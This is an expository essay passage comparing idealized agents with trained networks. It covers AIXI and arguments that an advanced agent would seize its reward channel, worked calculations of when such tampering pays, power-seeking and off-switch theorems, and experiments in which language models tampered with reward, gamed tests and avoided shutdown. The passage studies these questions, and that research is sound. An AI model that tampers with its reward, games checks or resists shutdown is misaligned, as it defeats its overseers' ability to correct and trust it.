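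Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for ReLU networks. Suppose that a small network, w neurons wide and d layers deep, can explain the data. If we draw at random from all the networks of width W and depth D that fit n training examples, then with high probability the error rate is at most about

wdWD / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. The small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, and the large networks that behave like it crowd out the bad ones. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. This need not conflict with the theorem about width. The bound grows with W, so a wider network may need more data, and Alexander and colleagues kept the data fixed. But nobody can carry out this random draw for a network of any useful size, as Madhow and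 Wang acknowledge. It is itself a kind of ideal learner, useful for separating what the architecture contributes from what the optimizer does.

Random search can improve a large language model if it starts from pretrained weights. *Iterative RandOpt* describes a method that adds random noise to a pretrained model's weights, keeps the altered copies that do best on a task, combines their answers by voting, distils them into one model and repeats the process. With OLMo-3-7B, an open model, the method reached 92.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and outperformed three standard training methods given the same amount of computation. But this gives us no reason to think that random search could have produced the pretrained model.

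### Gradient descent without noise

A less drastic change is to keep gradient descent and remove its randomness. SGD estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples, and many theorists suspected that the resulting noise helps training find networks that generalize. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments that computed the slope from the whole training set at each step. A ResNet-18 trained this way, still with randomly altered copies of the images, reached 95.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and matched a highly tuned SGD baseline.

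They removed the remaining randomness by enlarging the dataset tenfold once and then leaving it fixed:

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 95.20% |
| Whole training set, longer training | 88.44% |
| Whole training set, with gradient clipping and an added regularizer | 95.11% |

Noise isn't necessary for generalization, but removing it lowered performance by almost seven points until the experimenters added other techniques. The results cover a narrow range of image classifiers, though a few counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that generalization requires noise. The network still learned by gradient descent, so the results don't count against the evidential view. If anything, they make that view easier to defend, since a toy and its target may be able to differ in batch size without behaving very differently.

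### Transformers with hand-written weights

Instead of searching for weights, we can write them directly. *Tracr* does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. For example, a program can compute, at each position, what share of the letters so far are x. It marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. For the text "x a x x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

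The compiler gives each variable in the program its own directions in the transformer's internal state. It turns a step that handles one position at a time, such as marking the letter, into weights in a feed-forward layer, and a step that combines positions into an attention head. In this example, the head attends equally to every position so far, so it outputs the average of the marks. The compiler then arranges the steps in layers so that each variable is computed before the steps that use it.

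This tidiness makes compiled transformers unrealistic test beds. Their variables have separate directions, so nothing is in superposition, and there are no leftovers from memorization like those in the grokking networks. An interpretability tool might therefore succeed on a compiled transformer and fail on a trained one. *Tracr* describes limits in expressivity, efficiency and realism, some of them fundamental, and predicts that nobody will compile a full language model this way.

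In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta and colleagues tried to combine a known algorithm with more natural weights. They chose a circuit in advance and trained transformers to contain it by swapping activity between runs. For the program above, the experimenter could run the network on "x a" and "a a", then copy its activity for the first letter's mark from the second run into the first. The same swap in the program changes the final answer from 1/2 to 0, so gradient descent adjusts the weights until the network's answer changes in the same way. A stricter version of the method also swaps activity *outside* the intended circuit and penalizes any effect on the output, so that the network can't compute the answer elsewhere. The strict version reproduced the circuits from *Tracr* correctly, and the ordinary one did not.

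The benchmark contains 86 of these transformers. Gupta and colleagues used it to compare methods for finding circuits, and ACDC, one of the automated methods, did substantially better than two versions of subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues describe the models as realistic for their size, but each is very small and has a single algorithmic circuit, whereas a language model performs many overlapping tasks. A method that succeeds on these models may still fail on a large one, but they argue that a method that fails on them will also fail on a large one.

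These transformers are a difficult case for the simplest form of the evidential view. They have training continuity because gradient descent set their weights, but they aren't evidence of which algorithm training would have found, because the researchers chose the algorithm. Training continuity can add evidence only about the parts of the outcome that researchers left to training.

### What training makes of a hand-built design

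Hand-built networks can still show what a network is able to compute, and researchers can then check whether training produces the same solution. One example is the Universal-AND problem. Given m inputs that are each on (1) or off (0), with few on at once, the network must report for every pair whether both are on. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs. One neuron can handle one pair by computing ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are on, but covering every pair this way takes 4,950 neurons.

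Letting pairs of inputs share neurons takes fewer neurons than giving each pair its own. Suppose we connect each input to a random tenth of 1,000 neurons, and each neuron adds up its inputs and subtracts 1 before the ReLU. Any two inputs then share about ten neurons, and we average those neurons' outputs to get a reading for the pair. If exactly those two inputs are on, the reading is 1. If only one of them is on, along with a third input, about one in ten of the shared neurons also receives the third, so the reading is about 0.1. The errors stay small as long as few inputs are on.

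Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on such savings. For a broad class of problems that includes pairwise logic, a network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons to compute m′ outputs. For 4,950 outputs that is around 200 neurons, ignoring the unknown constant, so the bound allows outputs to share neurons extensively.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with a limited number of neurons on Universal-AND to see whether it would learn a construction of this kind. It instead learned a dense circuit in which every neuron contributes to every output. The theoretical constructions work, but anyone who had used them to predict the trained network's mechanism would have been wrong.

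The 50-neuron network from the section on superposition was misleading in a different way, because its apparent success came from an accidental mixture of its inputs. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* reports that the network's score improved in proportion to the size of the mixture, and that the learned weights were concentrated in the directions where the mixture was strongest. The researchers hadn't noticed the mixture, but training fitted the network to it, which would not have happened with a hand-built design.

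Both cases are evidence that gradient descent plays a role, because the constructions show only that a circuit exists, not whether training will find it. Gradient descent can still find shared circuits, since the 50-neuron network shared its neurons among all the functions after researchers removed the mixture and changed the loss.

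## AIXI and the argument about reward

The hand-built networks described so far have the same parts as trained ones, but AIXI has no weights and no training run. Alignment researchers have still used AIXI and similar agents to argue that a capable enough AI system would try to take control of its own reward. Other researchers have since trained systems that do something similar, so we can assess how much of their behavior the argument predicted.

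### The equation

In each cycle k of its life, AIXI takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the rule for choosing the action, for a life of m cycles, in one line:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖ,rₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘ,rₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The AIXI equation is easiest to read from right to left. Each q is a program that computes what the environment would send back in response to AIXI's actions, so it is one hypothesis about the world. The last sum covers every program whose output matches both AIXI's history so far and the future under consideration. The program's length in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves its weight. If a 10-bit program and a 13-bit program both fit the history, the shorter one counts eight times as much. AIXI learns because programs that contradict its history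 drop out of the sum.

The expression in square brackets is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating sums and maxima describe how AIXI plans. Each sum averages over what the environment might send next, and each maximum assumes that AIXI will then take its best action. A chess program that searches ahead does much the same with its own moves and its opponent's replies.

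No computer can evaluate this exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell whether a given one will ever produce its next output. AIXI is only limit-computable, which means a computer could make a series of guesses at the best action that eventually settles on the right one, but could never confirm that the guesses had settled. Programmers have built approximations. The most powerful one Hutter knew of in 2012 replaced the sum over programs with a method from data compression, and the full search with a sampling technique that had worked well in computer Go. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pacman without anyone giving it the rules.

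The important symbol for the argument about reward is rₖ, a number that the environment sends. The designer may intend it to mean that a room is clean or a game is won, but the equation contains only the number.

In this set-up, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) also describes, the agent is outside its environment. AIXI isn't computable, so none of the programs it considers can contain AIXI. AIXI can form hypotheses about the wires that carry its reward, but not about the calculation that determines its actions.

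Hutter considered whether a robot with an AIXI brain would take drugs, by which he meant hack its own reward system. He thought it probably wouldn't, because it would die and lose its future reward. He also expected the robot to manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. Both answers depend on the robot's surroundings as well as on the equation. A long-term planner avoids hacking its reward if doing so is fatal, but it no longer has that reason to hold back if it can secure its survival first.

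### The argument that an advanced agent would intervene

Ten years later Hutter co-authored a much less reassuring argument. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analysed an idealized agent that learns its goal from what it observes. They argue that such an agent can never fully separate a message about the goal from what the message refers to. If we send a large reward because we are pleased with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased us.

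The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains this with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives that reading as its reward. The agent's history fits two hypotheses, that reward follows the box and that reward follows the camera. More experience of the same kind can't separate them, because both predict it equally well. So the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Its reward matches the paper, which rules out the first hypothesis, and from then on the agent maximizes what the camera sees.

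Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to make that a little less likely. It would therefore compete with us for all the energy on Earth.

Cohen and colleagues rely on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human does. This includes hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
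2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the hypothesis that reward is whatever arrives through the physical channel.
4. An experiment that separates this hypothesis from the intended one is possible and cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably manage it.
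6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a contest, if winning is possible at all.

The first four assumptions support the claim that the agent would test its reward channel and act on the result. The claim that people couldn't stop it also depends on the last two.

Cohen and colleagues accept that the third assumption depends on the agent's circumstances. For an agent that has only ever seen chess boards, the hypothesis "the world is a chess board and winning brings reward" takes far fewer bits to specify than "the world is a planet with a computer on it, and reward comes from a memory cell in that computer." Such an agent could reasonably ignore the memory cell. An agent that runs a business has to model the planet anyway, so it needs few extra bits to specify the second hypothesis.

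### When a test is worth taking

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the agent doesn't need to think the channel hypothesis likely. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and ordinary work yields a reward of 0.7 per step. Seizing the reward channel yields 1 per step if reward is whatever enters the channel, and 0 otherwise. The agent gives the channel hypothesis probability p.

If it never tests the hypothesis, it earns 100 × 0.7 = 70. If it spends one step seizing the channel, there are two possibilities. With probability p it earns 1 immediately and 1 on each of the other 99 steps, for a total of 100. Otherwise it earns nothing on that step and goes back to work, for a total of 99 × 0.7 = 69.3. The test is worth taking when

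100p + 69.3(1 − p) > 70

which gives p > 0.7 / 30.7, or about 0.023. An agent that had to choose one course and keep to it for all 100 steps would need p to be above 0.7. The test lowers the threshold because a bad result costs only 0.7.

If these are the only two hypotheses, AIXI's weighting lets us express the threshold in bits. A channel hypothesis that takes five more bits to write than the intended one has probability 1/33, or about 0.030, so AIXI runs the test. If it takes six more bits, the probability is 1/65, or about 0.015, and AIXI continues its work without running the test.

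The threshold also falls as the agent looks further ahead.

| Steps remaining | Probability needed to justify a test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.0023 |

This is why Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, designing agents to care only about the near future, as one of the remedies. The fourth assumption matters just as much. If a failed test ended the run, perhaps because someone switched the agent off, the agent would earn nothing afterwards and the threshold for 100 steps would return to 0.7.

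The example understates the designers' problem in one respect, because it allows the agent to discover that the channel hypothesis is false. An agent that learns about reward only through the channel will see a 1 after seizing the channel, whatever the designers intended. Cohen and colleagues therefore say that no observation can refute the hypothesis.

### Turner's objection

The calculation assumes an agent that chooses actions by the reward it expects from them. Alex Turner, lead author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with reward doesn't generally produce such an agent. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

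His argument starts from what reward does in policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. In the simplest of them, each update has the form

θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

θ is the policy network's weights, π(a | s) is the probability the network gives action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and η is again the step size. A larger R raises that probability more. Reward is part of the rule that chooses actions in AIXI, but here it is part of the rule that changes the weights, and the network need not represent it.

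Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led there, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no trained tendency to seek button presses, because it has never acted to get the button pressed. It can also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor. Turner thinks people usually avoid becoming addicts for a similar reason.

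Turner argues that training for high reward selects equally for everything that goes along with reward, so it need not produce agents that want reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. Evolution similarly selected for genetic fitness but produced humans, who mostly want other things.

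Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that their conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He agrees that AIXI would kill us and then seize its reward, unless its reward was something like a constant. But as far as he knows, AIXI isn't the limit of any system that people train by reinforcement learning. AIXI Labs believes roughly the opposite, and neither side has a proof.

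This objection is a very pure form of the evidential view. Familiarity can hardly explain it in Turner's case, since he wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and had himself proved theorems about optimal agents.

### Replies to Turner

In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply by the writer Gwern, who argues that reward *is* the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that searches a model of its environment for actions with high predicted reward has reward in its choice rule, as AIXI does. The ways it can consider getting reward depend on what the model contains. AlphaZero searches for moves that lead to wins, but its model includes only the board, so it cannot consider tampering with the computer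 it runs on.

Defenders of the original argument also point to tasks that no agent can do well without investigating reward. Suppose we give an agent a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To succeed, it has to form theories about what earns points and act on them, whatever its deeper motives. If it learns to do this in games, it may do it elsewhere too. This reply seems right about the games, but a player can work very hard for a high score without wanting to rewrite the memory that stores it. The argument that the agent would intervene in its own reward holds only if the agent wants the stored number more than it wants to win.

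Language models pose the most serious difficulty for Turner. In his story, an agent learns to care about trash before it has any concept of reward. A language model, however, has been trained on text about reward, reinforcement learning and wireheading (seizing control of one's own reward) before its reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward are already there for that training to strengthen. Turner wrote in his 2022 essay that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since accepted the point and now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

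### What trained systems have done

"Reward hacking" can mean several things, which makes the experiments easy to misread. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, formally defines it as the case where optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if a higher expected score on it can never mean a lower expected true score, and shows that such proxies are usually unavailable. Like the argument about AIXI, this result was reached without training a network, and it leaves open whether training will find the policies that exploit the difference between the proxy and the true reward.

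*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case in which the agent interferes with how the reward is computed or observed. A model that writes a program containing the expected test answers instead of a general solution is exploiting a poor measure, which calls for better tests. A model that edits the code that counts passed tests is interfering with the measurement, which calls for designs that keep the reward signal out of the agent's control. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, one model that had to make a function run fast reportedly overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Whether that counts as tampering depends on whether we regard the timer as part of the reward or as an instrument that feeds it.

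Cohen and colleagues' argument is about reward tampering, but most of the reward hacking people have seen in language models exploits flaws in the reward without tampering with it.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, was an early attempt to elicit tampering. They trained a version of the language model Claude on a series of tasks it could cheat at, beginning with flattery and moving on to more serious cheating, and then gave it the chance to change its own reward code. It did so in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 trials, out of about 33,000. The experiment showed that cheating could spread to the reward itself without direct training on that step, but that this was rare even after training meant to encourage it. The models were far weaker than today's, so the rate is poor evidence about current systems.

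Small trained agents tamper with their reward much more readily when they can do so throughout training. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents had to solve puzzles in a grid world, such as fetching a key to open a door. Their reward was homeostatic, which means that, like hunger, it depended on keeping an internal quantity near a target. Some agents also had an action that tampered with this reward.

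| Task | Runs solved with the tamper action | Runs solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, four settings combined | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |
| DoorKey, with a cost of 0.01 for each press | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridorS3R1 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The experimenters had calculated how large the penalty for the action would have to be before an optimal agent on a small grid stopped taking it, and 0.01 was below that level. The trained agents mostly behaved as the optimal agent would. The experimenters had expected 6 solutions in 20 on the third task, so tampering did more damage than they had predicted.

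This outcome would be expected from AIXI, but also from Turner's account. An agent that tries the tamper action once in every thousand steps will try it about a thousand times in a million steps. If reward follows, training makes the action more common, even if the agent has no hypothesis about where reward comes from. Turner discusses this possibility and recommends keeping the button away from an agent until it can understand what pressing the button would do to it. The result therefore supports Cohen and colleagues' prediction that reward channels within an agent's reach are dangerous, but not their reasoning for it.

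Testing the reasoning requires knowing whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) attempts this by changing a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards and measuring how much its behaviour changes. A model that seeks reward should adapt to the new beliefs, whereas one that has only learned a trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, should keep using it whatever it believes about the grader.

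The study applied the method to two language models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had turned into reward hackers through reinforcement learning on programming tasks marked by unit tests. This training had made both models more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. Both still hacked their rewards after the experimenters altered the models' beliefs, so the procedure had not simply removed the behaviour under study.

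This result is the closest of these to the ideal agent's reasoning. It supports part of the first assumption, that a trained system can hold a view about what brings reward and act on it. It also counts against the strongest reading of Turner's essay, on which reward shapes behaviour without the system taking it into account. But the models adjusted their answers to suit the grader, which falls short of tampering with the grading, and the study did not show them testing whether reward follows the task or the channel. They may also care about the grader's verdict as a sign of having done the task.

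The trained systems are mostly evidence that reward tampering can occur, and only partly evidence that it occurs for the reason Cohen and colleagues gave. Cohen and colleagues were right to worry about tampering, but they did not predict how often a language model would do it, or that it would much more often game tests without altering the reward itself.

### Ideal agents as a way to find confusion

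Some people who worked with ideal agents would say that this comparison judges the models by the wrong standard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early theoretical work on alignment, chose its problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay by Nate Soares, gives the example of alignment problems that would remain even with lots of computing power and very simple goals. If we don't know how to make an unlimited computer reliably pursue a simple goal, more computing power won't help, because we don't yet know what the computer should calculate.

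The usual precedent for studying ideal models is chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by searching the whole tree of legal moves, which no computer could do then or can do now. But the description made clear what good play consists of, and programmers could then look for approximations that computers could run. A computer beat the world champion in 1997. Chess is a somewhat too favourable precedent, though, because that computer searched a tree of moves much as Shannon had described, while language models don't search over programs the way AIXI does.

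*Safety engineering target selection and alignment theory* compares MIRI's work to developing calculus before launching a rocket. Someone might ask what would go wrong without calculus, such as the pilot failing to add up some tiny vectors in time. MIRI answered that its researchers worked on topics such as logical uncertainty because the existing theory was inadequate, and that they did not have a particular failure of a particular system in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, extended the comparison in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). In his dialogue, researchers who don't yet understand gravity study a cannonball that circles a perfectly round Earth. They want to find out whether they understand orbits at all before anyone tries to steer a rocket to the moon, and they don't plan to fire such a cannonball.

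This is a good defence of studying AIXI, but it greatly limits what we can conclude from the model. If the model exists to expose gaps in our understanding, the fact that AIXI would seize its reward doesn't predict what a trained network will do, so Turner's objection doesn't affect the defence. Anyone who wants to make that prediction has to argue separately that the result applies to trained networks. Cohen and colleagues can't rely on this defence, because they make a prediction about advanced agents in general, and their six assumptions are an attempt to supply that argument.

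The defence also assumes that removing a limitation always makes the problem easier. That is true of chess, where more computing power only improves play, but it may not be true of reward. An agent with unlimited computation considers every hypothesis about its reward channel, including those a limited learner would never form, so the simplified problem may contain a difficulty that the real one lacks. Researchers working on the simplified problem might then solve something harder than necessary, or give up too soon.

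Work on ideal agents has been reasonably good at clearing up confusion. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues used formal models to work out when an agent gains by tampering with its reward process, and which designs remove that incentive. The same theoretical tradition produced the distinction between gaming a measure and seizing control of it, which researchers who experiment on language models now need in order to describe their findings.

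## Utility maximizers in small decision problems

AIXI has to plan for every environment that a computer program could generate. Other ideal agents in alignment research face much smaller problems, some with only a handful of possible situations, so we can work out their best choices by hand. Two well-known papers use such problems to study whether an agent would let people switch it off. One appeared at NeurIPS and the other at IJCAI, both major AI conferences, although neither involved a trained agent.

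### The power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues asked whether agents that choose perfectly would tend to seek power and avoid shutdown, whatever their goals. They worked with Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. An MDP consists of:

- a set of states the agent can be in
- a set of actions
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action
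- a reward R(s) for each state s
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much future rewards count

An optimal policy maximizes the expected value of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

When γ = 1, the agent doesn't discount future rewards and maximizes its average reward per step over an endless run. The rewards it collects on the way to the states where it spends the long run don't affect this average.

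Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left takes it to end state A. Going right takes it to a junction, where it can choose between end states B, C and D. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there forever. We draw each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. With no discounting, going left is best only if A has the highest reward of the four end states. Each is equally likely to have it, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. If A stands for shutdown, the agent usually avoids shutdown, even though the rewards weren't chosen to favor survival. An agent that looks only one step ahead would compare A with the junction, so the probability would be 1/2.

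The theorem doesn't require independent rewards. It can start from any reward function, such as one that gives the four end states rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. These rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, and Turner and colleagues call the set of all these arrangements an orbit. A gets the 4 in six arrangements, so going right is optimal in the other 18.

The symmetry condition requires that we can swap states in pairs so that each of the agent's long-run options on the left becomes one of its long-run options on the right. Here, swapping A with B is enough. If a reward function makes going left best, swapping the rewards of A and B makes going right best, so going left can never be best for most reward functions in the orbit. The theorem also requires that the options being compared share no states with the agent's other useful options.

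Shutdown usually fits this condition because it is a single state with no exit, while an agent that stays on can still reach many other states. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to one game-over state, while avoiding it leaves thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents would generally stop us from deactivating them if they physically could.

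Turner and colleagues define a state's power as roughly the average reward that an optimal agent could get from it, across many possible reward functions. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no discounting, A has power 1/2 and the junction has power 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three rewards. An action that leads to a state with more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In another small environment they constructed, an action leading to a state with power 3/4 was optimal with probability only 1/3, because for most reward functions it was a detour.

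### What the 3/4 depends on

The figure of 3/4 changes if we drop the assumption that rewards are independent and identically distributed.

| How the rewards are distributed | Probability that going right is optimal |
|---|---|
| Independently, from one continuous distribution | 3/4 |
| As above, but B, C and D always share one reward | 1/2 |
| A's reward is uniform from 0 to 2, the others' from 0 to 1 | 3/8 |
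| Only A has any reward | 0 |

In the third row, A's reward is above 1 with probability 1/2, and going left is then certain to be best. Otherwise, all four rewards are uniform from 0 to 1, and going right is best with probability 3/4. The overall probability that going right is best is therefore 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

The theorem still holds in every row because it is about rearrangements. In the third row, we could have given the wider range to any of the four end states. Going right is favoured if B, C or D gets it, and going left is favoured only if A does. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every rearrangement equal weight, while designers don't pick one at random and usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

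A network may also learn some goals more easily than others during training, and we can't tell from the MDP which goals those are.

Turner later objected to treating the theorems as predictions about trained agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) points out that a trained agent need not be even approximately optimal for its reward. Turner's essay on reward, from the same year, explains that this is because reward changes a network's weights and need not become the network's goal. If that is right, counting reward functions is not the same as counting the agents that training might produce. He also came to think that an agent that picks the highest-scoring of all possible plans is a bad idealization, because it would look for plans that exploit mistakes in the scoring. An agent that simply cared about the outcome would have no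 reason to do that.

Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as its goal, can redirect its choices to other options. They showed that very different procedures have this property, and that it is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. The result therefore applies to many more agents, but it still relies on counting an agent's possible settings and does not show which of them training would select.

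### Extending the argument to trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to close this gap. They start from the training-compatible goal set, the set of all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For the CoinRun player, this set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

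The agent now faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training never visited the states that follow, so it did not constrain their rewards. We can therefore swap these rewards and still have a goal that fits the training data.

For example, suppose a goal gives the shutdown state a reward of 5, which the agent collects once. It gives another state a reward of 2, and the agent can return to that state often enough for the reward to count 1.5 times after discounting. Shutting down is worth 5 and returning to the other state is worth 3. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 2 and carrying on is worth at least 7.5. Swapping rewards in this way pairs every goal that favours shutdown with one that doesn't. If the agent can return often enough to n states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With three such states that is 3/4 again, and with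 99 it is 99%.

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

1. The agent learns a goal during training.
2. Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible set.
3. There are finitely many states and actions.
4. No reward is negative.
5. The discount rate is high enough that future rewards count for a lot.
6. The agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

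The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which is close to the assumption of identically distributed rewards in the first row of the table. It also resembles the volume hypothesis, and Peleg and Hein found with image classifiers that gradient descent can give very different results from a random draw among the weights that fit the data. The sixth assumption matters too, because in this model the shutdown state and everything after it are completely new. If developers had trained the agent to shut down in similar situations, we would expect some of that training to generalize.

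Philosophers have raised further doubts about how much such results predict. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations no available option gives the agent more power than the others in any relevant sense, so the theorems don't help us predict its choice. The theorems are more likely to help if future agents have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that a catastrophe would frustrate many of the goals an agent might have. Even if most agents generally avoid shutdown, it takes further argument to show that they would avoid it when continuing to operate would lead to catastrophe.

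Some trained language models have avoided shutdown. As Thorstad recounts, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad also describes a follow-up in which researchers at DeepMind told three models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared.

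We would expect some avoidance of shutdown from the theorems, but these models may have been following their first instruction, to finish the problems. Their strong response to clearer wording suggests that confusion about the instructions explains much of the behaviour. All three models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

### Why an uncertain robot would wait

The robot in Stuart Russell's coffee example disables the human because coffee is all it values. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, who include Russell, asked what would change if the robot were unsure what to value. In their game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know whether a certain action would be good or bad for her. It has three choices:

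- It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which yields the action's utility U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the human knows the sign of U and chooses rationally. If U is positive she allows the action, and the result is U. If U is negative she switches the robot off, and the result is 0. Waiting is therefore worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0:

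E[max(U, 0)]

The expected value of waiting, E[max(U, 0)], can't be less than E[U], the value of acting, because max(U, 0) is never less than U. It also can't be less than 0, the value of switching off. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here the human's choice gives the robot information about U.

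For instance, if U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, she sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This equals 2 when e = 0.4. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by acting without asking. The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident.

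| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

In this example, the threshold is the chance that the robot's own best guess is wrong, so the robot defers as long as the human is less likely to be wrong.

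Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how unreliable she is. With β = 5, she errs about 12% of the time when 10 units of utility are at stake, but 45% of the time when only one unit is. Their conclusion is similar: the robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain and the human is more reliable. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

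Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that ignores good evidence about what people want is less useful to them. The game also leaves out other ways to learn about U. A robot that has other ways may prefer to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

The biggest difficulty is that the derivation assumes the robot wants to maximize the human's utility. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that this assumption seems to require solving the alignment problem first. Nobody trained the robot, but this matters less here than it does for the power-seeking theorems, because the off-switch game is a proposal for what to build. We would still need a way to train an agent with this goal, and the game doesn't provide one.

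### A proposal that researchers could train

Earlier theorems showed that agents meeting some natural-looking conditions often have reason to prevent or cause their own shutdown. One condition is that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley and colleagues instead suggest training agents to have incomplete preferences, with preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. They call this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

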